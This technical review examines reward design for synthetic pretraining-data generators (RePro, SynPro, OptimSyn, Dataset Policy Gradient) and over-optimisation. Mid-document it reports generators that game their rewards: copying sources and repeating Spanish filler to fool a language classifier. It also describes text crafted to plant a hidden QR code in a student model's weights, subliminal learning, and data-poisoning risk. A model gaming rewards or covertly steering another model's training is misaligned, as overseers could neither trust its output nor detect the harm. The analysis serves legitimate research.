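Yu and Xiong tried influence instead of DataMan as RePro's quality reward. The generator was Qwen3-4B, the reference set was FLAN, and the student was a 400-million-parameter model partway through pretraining. The reward stayed low for most of the run and then dropped sharply to zero, which they describe as "no rephrasing". They suggest that influence is too fine-grained a signal for the generator to find a way of rewriting that raised it consistently.

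The final zero is consistent with a generator that copies its sources. If Yu and Xiong subtracted the source's influence, as RePro does with DataMan scores, an exact copy would earn zero. A copy would also pass all three faithfulness checks, which they seem to have kept in this run.

The sizes of the rewards could explain why the generator learned to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that influence varies by about 0.01 across a page's eight rewrites. Even with the weight of 3 that RePro gives to DataMan, this changes the reward by only 0.03, while failing a faithfulness check lowers it by a full point. Training would then mostly teach the generator to avoid failing checks, and copying is the safest way to do that. Once all eight rewrites are copies, every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer push the generator to try anything else. This explanation follows from how GRPO works, but the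 reward curve alone isn't enough to confirm it.

SynPro, which Yu and Xiong built later, uses influence successfully alongside other rewards. The two set-ups differ in at least five ways.

| | RePro's influence run | SynPro |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | Effect of training on the text, measured on the reference set | The reversed test |
| Student | About a third of the way through training | Trained until it stopped improving |
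| Generator at the start | Qwen3-4B, with no earlier reinforcement learning | A 1-billion-parameter model already trained on quality and faithfulness |
| Other rewards | Apparently faithfulness only | Quality and faithfulness |
| Type of output | Rephrasing | Rephrasing and question-and-answer reformatting |

Two of SynPro's ablations narrow down the possible causes of the failure. The first removed the quality reward, leaving only influence and faithfulness, which are apparently the rewards the failed run used. The student still did better than one trained on repeated human text, so the lack of a quality reward probably doesn't explain the failure by itself. The second used a generator built from SynPro's small student and also worked, so the method doesn't depend on a strong generator. These ablations don't separate the effects of the influence estimate, the state of the student and the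 generator's earlier training.

The earlier training is a strong candidate explanation. If a generator already passes the faithfulness checks on nearly every rollout, the checks rarely distinguish one rollout from another, so small differences in influence can affect training. The student may matter too. One that has stopped improving gains little from most texts, so a rewrite that does teach it something should stand out more. Repeating RePro's failed run with a generator that had this earlier training, and changing nothing else, would directly test the first explanation.

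### Instructions for a larger model

OptimSyn gives its trained model more freedom than a rewriter has. Fan and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics, which here are lists of requirements for a question and answer about a document. It writes five rubrics for each document, and the fixed 235-billion-parameter model follows each one to write a question and answer. If the pair passes checks on format, triviality and safety, the reward is its influence; otherwise the reward is −0.1.

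The source documents were 18,665 book chapters, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and 26,435 medical texts. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction training. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of it on existing datasets. The last column below gives the best score among these copies on each test.

| Test | Student before training (%) | With OptimSyn (%) | Best other dataset (%) |
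|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, history | 22.8 | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| SuperGPQA, history | 20.8 | 26.1 | 24.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, humanities | 5.7 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 35.6 | 75.7 | 76.3 |
| HellaSwag | 35.7 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| DROP | 45.7 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| SuperGPQA, health | 28.1 | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine | 10.4 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
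| HealthBench | 70.1 | 74.8 | 80.4 |
| PubMedQA | 65.9 | 80.7 | 85.4 |
| MedQA | 51.5 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

Much of the improvement from the first column to the second probably comes from learning to answer questions in the expected form, which almost any instruction data can teach. On HellaSwag, for example, every other dataset in the comparison raised the student from 35.7% to at least 59%.

The last column is a demanding comparison because the best rival dataset may differ from row to row. OptimSyn leads on four tests and ties on one, and no single rival beats it on more than two of the six tests in its subject area. That is a good result, but weaker than the paper's summary claims. The summary says OptimSyn decisively outperforms the other medical datasets on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, but a rival scored higher on both.

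The table also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the influence reward, since a 235-billion-parameter model wrote OptimSyn's data. Sampling 10 or 15 rubrics per document, instead of 5, produced both higher rewards and better student models, which is a more direct sign that the reward helps.

Training made the rubrics more specific to their documents. Terms such as "completeness", "information density" and "logical soundness" replaced general words such as "focus" and "short". These terms resemble the criteria of a quality scorer like DataMan, so here the influence reward led to fairly conventional ideas of good text. The set-up probably encourages this, since the trained model affects the data only through its instructions and a capable fixed model writes every question and answer.

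### Targets that no prompt mentions

Thrush and colleagues removed most such restrictions to test how precisely the Dataset Policy Gradient can control a student. Their generator, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct, always received the same instruction, to rephrase a Wikipedia article and keep its meaning. They used no quality reward, faithfulness reward or KL penalty, and rewarded each text only for its effect on a chosen property of the student.

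In one experiment, that property was a picture in the weights of the student, GPT-2. The researchers chose a patch of 21 by 21 numbers in the matrix that turns GPT-2's internal state into word predictions. Each number stood for one pixel, which was black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered that number. After 200 updates to the generator, GPT-2 was trained in the ordinary way on the generator's rewrites, and the changes in the patch formed a QR code that a phone could scan.

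Thrush and colleagues ran the QR experiment only once, without a separate test on unseen articles. They did test on unseen articles in further experiments with a smaller picture, the number 67 in 42 pixels. The only version that got every pixel right calculated the rewards by following the student through all 96 steps of training with Adam, and it needed a second run with a different sample of articles. Versions that followed the student for 1 or 8 steps did worse, and no version based on plain gradient descent (SGD) succeeded.

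Two other experiments had targets that are visible in the text. In one, the target was a lower loss on a German, Spanish, French or Italian translation of LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction. With Adam-based rewards, the generator learned to write in the target language in all four cases, even though the articles and the prompt were in English.

In the other, the target was a lower loss on a random-looking identifier of 32 characters. In the published samples, the generator was writing zeros and hyphens in roughly the layout of an identifier after 109 updates. After 159 it was writing strings with many of the right characters in place, and by 209 it wrote the identifier, followed by the solution to an unrelated mathematics problem. It could learn in stages because partly correct text lowered the student's loss a little. RePro's generator apparently found no such gradual way to raise its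 reward.

The SGD version never learned any part of the identifier and did not switch languages, but the language experiment shows that it had some use. Thrush and colleagues trained a student on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured the student's perplexity, a form of prediction error, on LAMBADA passages not used in the reward.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
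|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untrained generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator trained with SGD-based influence | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Generator trained with Adam-based influence | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Generator rewarded by a fastText language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| LAMBADA's own training passages | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

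The SGD version cut the Spanish perplexity by almost three-quarters without writing in Spanish, so the plain gradient product contains some useful information even where it falls short of the target. The SGD version may have picked up LAMBADA's narrative style, which would help in any language. The comparison was fair to SGD, since the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates for it on each task and did not tune Adam's.

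In the fastText row, the generator clearly gamed its reward, which was the probability a small classifier gave that a text was in the target language. For Spanish, the generator ended up endlessly repeating "el año en el año" ("the year in the year"). The classifier apparently classifies this as Spanish, but training on it made the student worse at predicting Spanish fiction than it was before training.

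### What a reference set rewards

The Spanish generator learned to write fiction as well as Spanish. One source text was a short article about an Armenian politician, Vardan Bostanjyan. Midway through training, the generator rewrote it as an English story in which Bostanjyan discusses a book with a woman named Sheila. Later versions were in Spanish, and the last is a scene about two people on a roof that doesn't mention the politician. The researchers wanted to know whether the generator would learn Spanish, but their reference set, LAMBADA, consists of fiction, so writing stories also lowered the loss.

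Every reference set has this problem, because its loss covers everything in its texts, not only what the developer cares about. Suppose each reference item has 50 tokens, of which 40 are standard question wording and layout and 10 are the answer (the figures are invented). One rewrite makes the student better at predicting the wording and layout, and lowers the loss on each of those 40 tokens by 0.05. Another teaches a relevant fact and lowers the loss on each of the 10 answer tokens by 0.15. The average loss falls by 40 × 0.05 / 50 = 0.04 for the first rewrite and by 10 × 0.15 / 50 = 0.03 for the second, so the rewrite that teaches only wording and layout gets the higher reward.

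A developer can reduce this effect by counting only the loss on the answers, as Li and colleagues do. The style of the answers and any mistakes in them still affect the reward. If a reference answer is wrong, text that teaches the wrong answer has positive influence. In the identifier experiment, which is the extreme case, the generator learned to reproduce reference text that had no value.

OptimSyn's and SynPro's reference sets resemble some of their tests, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues took OptimSyn's medical reference set from the test split of MedQA, one of the tests in the results table. Even if they evaluated on other MedQA questions, the reward came from the same exam. OptimSyn's MedQA score only equals that of the best rival dataset, so it shows no sign of a large unfair advantage.

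For the humanities, the reference set was the development split of MMLU-Pro's history questions, which is separate from the test questions. OptimSyn's largest lead over the best rival, 4.2 percentage points, is on MMLU-Pro history. This could mean influence rewards work best when the reference set is close to the real goal, or that the student learned patterns specific to one benchmark. The leads on other tests, such as 3.0 points on SuperGPQA's health questions, are better evidence that the student learned something general.

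SynPro's reference set, FLAN, may share datasets with its tests. FLAN, as Google researchers first published it in 2021, is a collection of about 60 existing datasets, including ARC, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. These account for six of SynPro's nine tests, since ARC has an easy and a hard version. Yu and Xiong say the reference set does not overlap with the evaluation, which could mean that they removed those datasets or only that no test question appears in the reference set. If the datasets stayed in, the reward favoured text that helps with the same kinds of questions as the tests.

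In SynPro's published scores, adding the influence reward raised the student's accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points on the six tests that have counterparts in FLAN, and by 0.6 points on the other three (CommonsenseQA, SIQA and SciQ). A reward that partly taught the format of the tests would produce this pattern, but nine tests of one small student are too few to establish that this happened. The overlap also can't explain most of SynPro's advantage over repeating the human text, because the complete system gained more on the three tests outside FLAN (4.3 points) than on the other six (3.1 points).

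It is sensible to keep some tests that share neither questions nor format with the reference set. Thrush and colleagues used separate LAMBADA passages for the reward and for testing. This rules out gains from memorised passages, but both sets are fiction, so a shift towards fiction still raises the test scores.

### Effects that readers cannot see

A person who read the Spanish stories would notice at once that something had gone wrong, but the text that put pictures in GPT-2's weights is harder to spot. Thrush and colleagues print several samples from the generator that encoded the number 67, all based on an article about a German rally co-driver. They describe the final sample as a coherent rewrite, which is somewhat generous. The samples contain odd phrases and invented details, and one calls the co-driver a firefighter. But the earliest sample, from the fourth update, is just as flawed,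 and nothing in the later ones suggests a hidden picture. A reader would probably take the samples for the work of a weak paraphrasing model.

The picture is hard to see because the effect is spread very thinly. The QR code has 441 pixels, each black or white, and GPT-2 trained on 98,304 rewrites. In principle, the data needs to convey only one yes-or-no choice for every 223 rewrites. Each rewrite involves dozens of harmless choices, such as "began" or "started", and any of them can push a weight very slightly up or down. Training adds up these pushes, but a person reads one text at a time. (In practice the generator surely needs far more than one choice per pixel, since it can't control the pushes exactly.)

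The experiments did not include a strict faithfulness check, which would have rejected many of these rewrites. Such a check would not necessarily remove the effect, because training on two faithful paraphrases with different wording also changes the weights differently. A few samples are also not enough to show that the data is undetectable, since a statistical comparison with the untrained generator's rewrites might well find unusual word frequencies.

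Some targets in the weights cannot stay hidden. When the goal was to shrink the whole prediction matrix, the generator ended up writing strings of unrelated words. An effect seems to be more visible the further the generator has to depart from normal writing to produce it.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that harmless-looking text can change a model. In its best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. The researchers filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

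The effect appeared mainly when both models came from the same starting weights, and generally did not appear between different base models. It is therefore a possible concern for Montessori-Instruct, whose larger student is the base version of its generator, but much less so for RePro and SynPro, whose students start from random weights.

In the QR code experiment, the generator was a Llama model and the student was GPT-2, so the result doesn't depend on shared weights. It did require hundreds of rounds of training aimed at that particular student. In the owl experiment, the preference passed between the models without anyone training the generator to transmit it. Together, the results show that text can have effects its readers would not expect, whether or not anyone intends them. Neither shows that this happens in ordinary synthetic data, or how large the effects would be.

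Thrush and colleagues warn that an attacker could use their method to poison training data by adding text that gives a model a hidden bias or behaviour. Reading samples of the data would be a weak defence. In their picture experiments, however, the generator trained against the exact model that would later learn from its text, and that model's further training used only that text. An outsider who contributes a small part of a large corpus has much less control, and later training on other text might erase a delicate pattern.

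Broader effects may be more robust. The text from the language experiment also worked when mixed with some ordinary web text, and on the base version of Llama 3.2, which was not the student the generator had trained for. Such effects could arise by accident as well as through an attack, because a generator trained on a reference set with an unnoticed bias would be rewarded for passing that bias on.

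## Combining the three rewards

SynPro rewards its generators for quality, faithfulness and influence at the same time, and retrains them as the student learns. Yu and Xiong released it in May 2026, seven months after RePro. Their paper provides most of the evidence on how the three rewards work together.

### The loop

SynPro has two generators, both built from the same 1-billion-parameter model. One rephrases documents and the other turns them into questions and answers. The procedure is as follows:

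1. Both generators train on quality and faithfulness alone, then rewrite every document in the human corpus.
2. The student trains on the human text and the rewrites together. After each pass through the data, the researchers measure its loss on FLAN, the reference set. They stop when a pass fails to improve on the better of the previous two.
3. The generators go through reinforcement learning again, now with an influence reward calculated from the student in its current state.
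4. The retrained generators rewrite the whole corpus. The new rewrites join the training set and the old ones stay in it.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, with the student continuing from its latest weights, until a round no longer lowers the FLAN loss. This took three rounds. Keeping the old rewrites helps. When Yu and Xiong trained the student on only the newest ones, SynPro lost more than a quarter of its advantage over repeating the human text.

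The reward for each rewrite is a weighted sum:

$$r = 1 \cdot r_{\text{quality}} + 1 \cdot r_{\text{faithful}} + 3 \cdot r_{\text{influence}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is DataMan's overall score, $r_{\text{faithful}}$ is 0 or 1, and $r_{\text{influence}}$ comes from the reversed test.

The effect of these weights depends on the scale of each score. The formula uses DataMan's score without rescaling it, and the paper reports average scores on DataMan's 1-to-5 scale. If the reward also uses that scale, one DataMan point adds as much to the reward as passing the faithfulness checks, or as an influence of 0.33.

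Yu and Xiong say they chose the weights so that quality and influence together would be on a similar scale to faithfulness. With raw scores, the average rephrased text earns 4.26 + 3 × 0.32 = 5.22 from quality and influence, and at most 1 from faithfulness. If their software divides DataMan's score by 5, the quality and influence total falls to 1.81, which fits their aim better. The paper doesn't mention dividing the score, so they probably used the raw one, but dividing it can change which rewrites get the highest reward.

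### Sums and gates

In a weighted sum, a rewrite can make up for failing one test by scoring higher on another. A *gate* prevents this by giving no credit to output that fails. OptimSyn, the system in which a small model writes instructions for a larger one, uses a gate:

$$R = V \cdot I - 0.1\,(1 - V)$$

$V$ is 1 if the question and answer pass the validity checks and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is their influence. Fan and colleagues check only format, triviality and safety, so a well-formed question with an invented answer could still pass.

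The example below compares the two approaches on SynPro's task. In it, the gate tests faithfulness, and a faithful rewrite earns its DataMan score plus three times its influence. The source is the earlier note about a bridge that opened in 1932 and carried no trains until 1958. All the scores are invented, and the figures in brackets are GRPO advantages.

| Rewrite | DataMan | Faithful | Influence | Sum | Sum, DataMan ÷ 5 | Gate |
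|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and accurate | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 5.9 (+0.36) | 2.7 (+0.98) | 4.9 (+1.06) |
| B: polished, with invented reasons for the delay | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 (+1.01) | 2.5 (+0.39) | −0.1 (−1.34) |
| C: almost a copy | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.3 (−1.36) | 1.9 (−1.37) | 3.3 (+0.29) |

With raw scores, B, the rewrite with the invented reasons, has the highest sum. Dividing DataMan's score by 5 puts A first, but B still gets a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely. Training would make B less likely only if the gate is used.

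One drawback of the gate is that B's failure lowers the group's mean so far that C, the near-copy, also gets a positive advantage. When some rollouts fail a gate, the generator mostly learns to pass it and learns less about which valid rewrite is best. When they all fail, every reward is −0.1 and the generator learns nothing from that source.

This last problem would probably have been rare in SynPro. Before reinforcement learning, 35% of the question-and-answer outputs were faithful, so if rollouts pass or fail independently, all eight would fail for only about 3% of sources. A gate was therefore a realistic option, but Yu and Xiong report no run with one.

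The size of the penalty for invalid text also matters, because influence can be negative. If a valid but harmful text could score below OptimSyn's penalty of −0.1, the generator would earn more reward by writing something invalid.

SynPro's sum may do less damage in practice than in the example, because most rewrites are already near the top of DataMan's scale. Training raised the average DataMan score of the model's rephrasings from 4.10 to 4.26, and their average influence from 0.28 to 0.32. Together these gains add 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.28 to the reward, much less than the one point that a rewrite loses by failing on faithfulness. The risk is greater for individual pages where a faithful rewrite scores 3 and an embellished one scores 5.

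Adding influence to the sum also discourages copying, which the faithfulness checks allow. After many passes, the student has largely memorised the human text, whose average influence is only 0.01. The influence term therefore adds about 3 × 0.31 = 0.93 points less for a copy than for an average rephrasing. This penalty applies even to pages that already have the top quality rating.

### Main results

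Yu and Xiong simulate a shortage by giving each student 5%, 10% or 15% of the human text that a standard scaling rule recommends for its size. They compare SynPro with repeating that text until the student stops improving, and with training on fresh human text, which would be unavailable in a real shortage. The *recovery ratio* is the share of the gap between these two that a method closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{repetition}}{\text{fresh text} - \text{repetition}}$$

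The accuracies in the table are averages over nine tests.

| Student | Human text (tokens) | Repetition | RePro | SynPro | Fresh text | SynPro's recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.4 billion | 0.436 | 0.456 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 88% |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 79% |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 0.473 | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.513 | 111% |
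| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 0.517 | 0.532 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 106% |
| 7 billion, about 1 billion active | 2.2 billion | 0.514 | – | 0.556 | 0.558 | 95% |

The last student is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Every other student in the RePro and SynPro experiments has at most 2.8 billion parameters.

SynPro beat repetition by 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points in every setting. Selecting which human text to repeat, by quality or by influence, helped far less, and neither method recovered more than 12% of the gap.

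SynPro also beats fresh human text in two settings, but both wins depend on one test, CommonsenseQA. The 1.1-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% on it with SynPro and 40.6% with fresh text. Without that test, the student's average is 0.571 with SynPro and 0.575 with fresh text, and recovery drops from 106% to 90%. For the 400-million-parameter student with 1.2 billion tokens, recovery drops from 111% to 99%. Yu and Xiong left CommonsenseQA out of RePro's evaluation because they found it unstable and uninformative. The safer conclusion is that SynPro recovers most of the benefit of fresh text, which is still a strong result.

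Fresh text has its clearest lead over SynPro on HellaSwag, where a model picks the natural continuation of a passage. The 1.1-billion-parameter student scored 52.6% with fresh text, 49.2% with SynPro and 45.9% with repetition. Questions, answers and paraphrases may lack the variety of ordinary prose. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, the same student scored 40.1% with SynPro and 35.8% with repetition.

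The paper's main measure is *effective tokens*, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same accuracy. When the small student has 0.8 billion tokens of human text, repetition gives 6.6 billion effective tokens, RePro gives 11.3 billion, and SynPro gives 34.1 billion, which is 5.2 times as many as repetition. This multiple ranges from 3.4 to 8.6 for the small student, depending on how much human text it has, and is 3.7 for the 1.1-billion-parameter student.

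These differences look larger as multiples than as accuracies because extra text brings diminishing gains. At the top of the small student's range, doubling the effective tokens from about 34 to 68 billion corresponds to only 1.5 points of accuracy, so an error of half a point in the student's score would change the effective tokens by about a quarter.

The methods also trained for different lengths of time. In the setting with 0.8 billion tokens, training on repeated text stopped after 10.9 billion training tokens, while training with SynPro and with fresh text both ran to 48.0 billion. Stopping repetition early is reasonable because more passes no longer helped. SynPro's advantage is therefore that it can benefit from further training, but it needs extra compute for that training and for writing the data.

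*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* offers a rough comparison at a larger scale. The method learns how documents relate to one another and uses this to write new ones. With students of 3 and 6 billion parameters, it delivered up to 60% of the improvement available from 20 times as much unique data. The two papers' percentages are not directly comparable because their baselines differ, but larger students do seem able to make similar gains from limited text.

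### What each reward adds

Yu and Xiong removed one reward at a time in the setting with 0.8 billion tokens of human text and a 400-million-parameter student.

| Rewards used to train the generators | Student's accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, faithfulness and influence | 0.5027 | 79% |
| Quality and faithfulness | 0.4908 | 52% |
| Quality and influence | 0.4849 | 39% |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.4848 | 39% |
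| Faithfulness and influence | 0.4792 | 26% |

Training the generator on quality and influence without faithfulness produced a student no better than one that learned from an untrained generator's rewrites. In this experiment, the influence reward did not replace comparison with the source, even though it comes from the student itself and might be expected to filter out harmful text. RePro's experiment with quality alone gave a similar result with a different student and different tests.

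Part of the explanation may be that training without the faithfulness reward had two effects that cancelled out. It made rephrasings less similar to their sources, with the average BERTScore falling from 0.68 to 0.52, but it raised the share of faithful question-and-answer outputs from 35% to 55%. With all three rewards, the BERTScore rose to 0.75 and the share of faithful question-and-answer outputs to 96%, so one of the largest effects of reinforcement learning was probably to teach the generator to answer its own questions correctly.

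Removing the faithfulness reward lowered the average score by 0.9 points on the three science tests and by 2.8 on the four commonsense tests, though much of the commonsense drop came from CommonsenseQA. False facts may therefore not be the main harm from ungrounded text, since they should lower scores most on tests of science knowledge.

Removing the quality reward reduced the student's performance the most, leaving it below the student with no reinforcement learning. This is surprising because DataMan's score on its own was of little use in RePro. The score seems to become useful once other rewards constrain the content. Yu and Xiong suggest that it encourages coherent text, which fits the large drop they found on commonsense tests when it was removed.

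Reinforcement learning with all three rewards adds 40 points of recovery over none. Removing influence loses 27 points, removing faithfulness 40 and removing quality 53. These losses add up to three times the total benefit, so the table doesn't give each reward a fixed share of it. The rewards depend on one another, and the experiments don't include generators trained on just one of them.

Some of these differences could be noise. Yu and Xiong report no repeated runs, and several of the nine tests have only a few hundred questions. A rough calculation from the test sizes gives each student's average a standard error of about 0.005, or 12 points of recovery. Comparing students on the same questions cancels part of this error, but randomness in training adds more. The near-identical scores of 0.4849 and 0.4848 are therefore partly luck, and the true effect of training without the faithfulness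 reward could be a modest gain or a modest loss.

There is stronger evidence that using all three rewards helps. The advantage also holds when CommonsenseQA is excluded, with the full system recovering 72%, compared with 47% without the influence reward, 47% without faithfulness and 33% without quality. These ablations all used the small student, so the best balance of rewards for a larger one is unknown.

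The form of the output matters as much as the rewards. Without its question-and-answer generator, SynPro recovered 29% of the gap, compared with 26% for RePro in the same setting. RePro has no influence reward or repeated retraining, so these two additions added only about three percentage points for rephrasing alone.

Similarly, training raised the average influence score of questions and answers from 0.12 to 0.29, but that of rephrasings only from 0.28 to 0.32. A model writing questions has more room to vary its output than one rephrasing text, since it can choose which facts to ask about. Rephrasing is still worth including, since SynPro recovered only 41% without it.

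A good prompt is also a strong baseline. Yu and Xiong gave the untrained model a prompt from Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia pretraining dataset, and recovered 44%. Two of the three pairs of rewards recovered less than this with reinforcement learning.

### How the generators change during training

All three rewards rise together in Yu and Xiong's plot of the first round of retraining against the small student. Faithfulness rises fastest and levels off early, and later gains come mostly from quality and influence. On 1,000 documents, influence and semantic similarity to the source had a correlation of only −0.09, so raising one did not require lowering the other.

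The early rise in faithfulness is odd, because both generators should already have learned to be faithful before this round. Each round may start again from the original model, which would explain the rise. If so, earlier training on faithfulness would not explain why an influence reward worked in SynPro after failing in RePro, and the student's state and the reversed test would be more likely reasons.

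Retraining keeps the data useful for longer. With the 1.1-billion-parameter student, the generators' new output after each update had positive influence consistently more often than the human text and early rewrites did. This is good evidence that the generators adapt to the student, at least as measured by the influence estimate.

Between the first and third versions of the generator, the share of factual questions rose from 45.3% to 54.1%, while analytical and comparative questions became less common. Yu and Xiong conclude that the influence reward steers the generator towards facts the student lacks.

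Their printed examples only partly support this. From a text about virtual reality, the first version generated questions about which law concerns mouse movement and what that law predicts. The third generated "What does the text discuss?" and a question about what form of stress "is mentioned in the text", which mean little to a student who can't see the source. It also added a claim that immersion can have lasting mental effects, which is not in the printed part of the source. Another page, about exam nerves, advises readers to imagine missing some problems and staying calm. The first retrained generator rephrased this as imagining "bypassing difficult problems", which is different advice.

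The shift towards factual questions may also have other causes. Short factual answers are easier to keep faithful, and many questions in the reference set have short answers, so the generator could earn more reward by asking such questions even if the student already knew the facts. Retraining the generator without the influence reward and counting its question types would help separate these explanations.

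## Over-optimisation: what it is and whether it must happen

As a generator trains, a developer can watch its proxy reward at every step. The developer mostly can't see something more important, which is how well a student would perform after training on what the generator writes at that step. Early in a run, both the reward and the student's performance usually rise. Over-optimisation begins when the reward keeps rising but the student stops improving. After that, the student's performance may stay flat or fall. Some definitions are stricter. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, so flat performance would not count.

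The clearest recent pair of curves showing over-optimisation comes from models that answer questions, not from data generators. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the researchers graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions with two judges, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, Claude's score had fallen to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's had risen to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

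A judge that is too generous by a constant amount would raise every score equally, so constant generosity can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers themselves, which had become more uniform and template-like late in training.

### Problems that look similar

| Problem | What happens | How to test for it |
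|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | The reward rises but the student no longer improves | Train students on output from several points in the run |
| Gaming a scorer | A flaw in the scorer raises the score | Inspect high-scoring texts for what earned the score |
| Overfitting | The generator does well only on the pages it trained on | Score its rewrites of new pages |
| Loss of variety | One generator's outputs become alike | Compare many outputs with each other |
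| Model collapse | Successive models lose rare words, topics and facts | Train several generations on each other's output |

Gaming can cause over-optimisation, but each can occur without the other. A generator might put a bold title on every page because titles raise its score, with no effect on the student. A student can stop improving even when every score is correct, as an example below shows. Some definitions combine the two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. It defines reward hacking as occurring only when optimisation increases the bias without raising the true reward.

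Training the generator on more source pages fixes overfitting, but not over-optimisation. Yu and Xiong describe RePro's quality-only run as overfitting, but its main problem was that a much higher DataMan score did not lead to a better student model. Training on ten times as many pages would not have changed what DataMan rewards.

A generator can lose variety even if its scorer is perfect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research that separates two effects of reinforcement learning. Reinforcing good samples concentrates probability on them, while penalising bad samples spreads the probability taken from them over the alternatives. Repeated training on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse even without a reward.

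### Selecting for a score selects for its errors

The simplest theory of over-optimisation treats training as a search for high-scoring texts. Suppose a text's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a text with score $s$ then has an expected true value of

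$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(value)}}{\text{Var(value)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If value and error vary equally, then on average half of a high score is error. For example, if each has a variance of 1, the best-scoring of eight texts has an average score of 2.01 but an average value of 1.01.

The fraction of a high score that reflects true value depends on which texts are being compared. This is one reason a scorer that works well as a filter can work poorly as a reward. Suppose the scorer's error has a variance of 1. If true value has a variance of 4 across all web pages, 80% of a high score reflects true value. If its variance is only 0.25 among eight rewrites of the same page, 20% does.

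Noise of this kind makes the highest-scoring text worse than its score suggests, but it never makes harder selection harmful. The student's curve turns down only if the errors are worse than this. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10 although its true value is −5. The table shows the average result of picking the highest-scoring text.

| Texts to choose from | Score, noise only | Value, noise only | Score, with tricks | Value, with tricks |
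|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −2.32 |

The tricks seldom turn up among eight or 100 texts, so they hardly matter at that scale. With 1,000 texts, the score is higher than before, but the chosen text is usually harmful. A generator can reach this point without sampling 1,000 rewrites of one page, because each update makes high-scoring kinds of text more common in the next batch.

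Gao and colleagues discuss both cases as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They attribute falling curves mainly to texts unlike any in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for instance, the scorer may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra length no longer helps.

### The scaling curves

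In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

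They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

and for picking the best of $n$ answers it followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later damage. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = 10.3$ with a gold score of 3.1, and is back at zero by $d = 28$. Whatever the constants, the formula puts the return to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

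Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that a small generator like RePro's is not safer just because it is small. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

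*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for these curves also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Montessori-Instruct trains its generator with such a method. The two-judge experiments in *Rubric Dropout* extend the pattern to language models that grade against written criteria, which is closer to how DataMan works.

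Aouad and colleagues added the amount of data behind the scorer, which the 2022 formula didn't describe cleanly. If a scorer learns from $M$ comparisons and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of $K$ from the original, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

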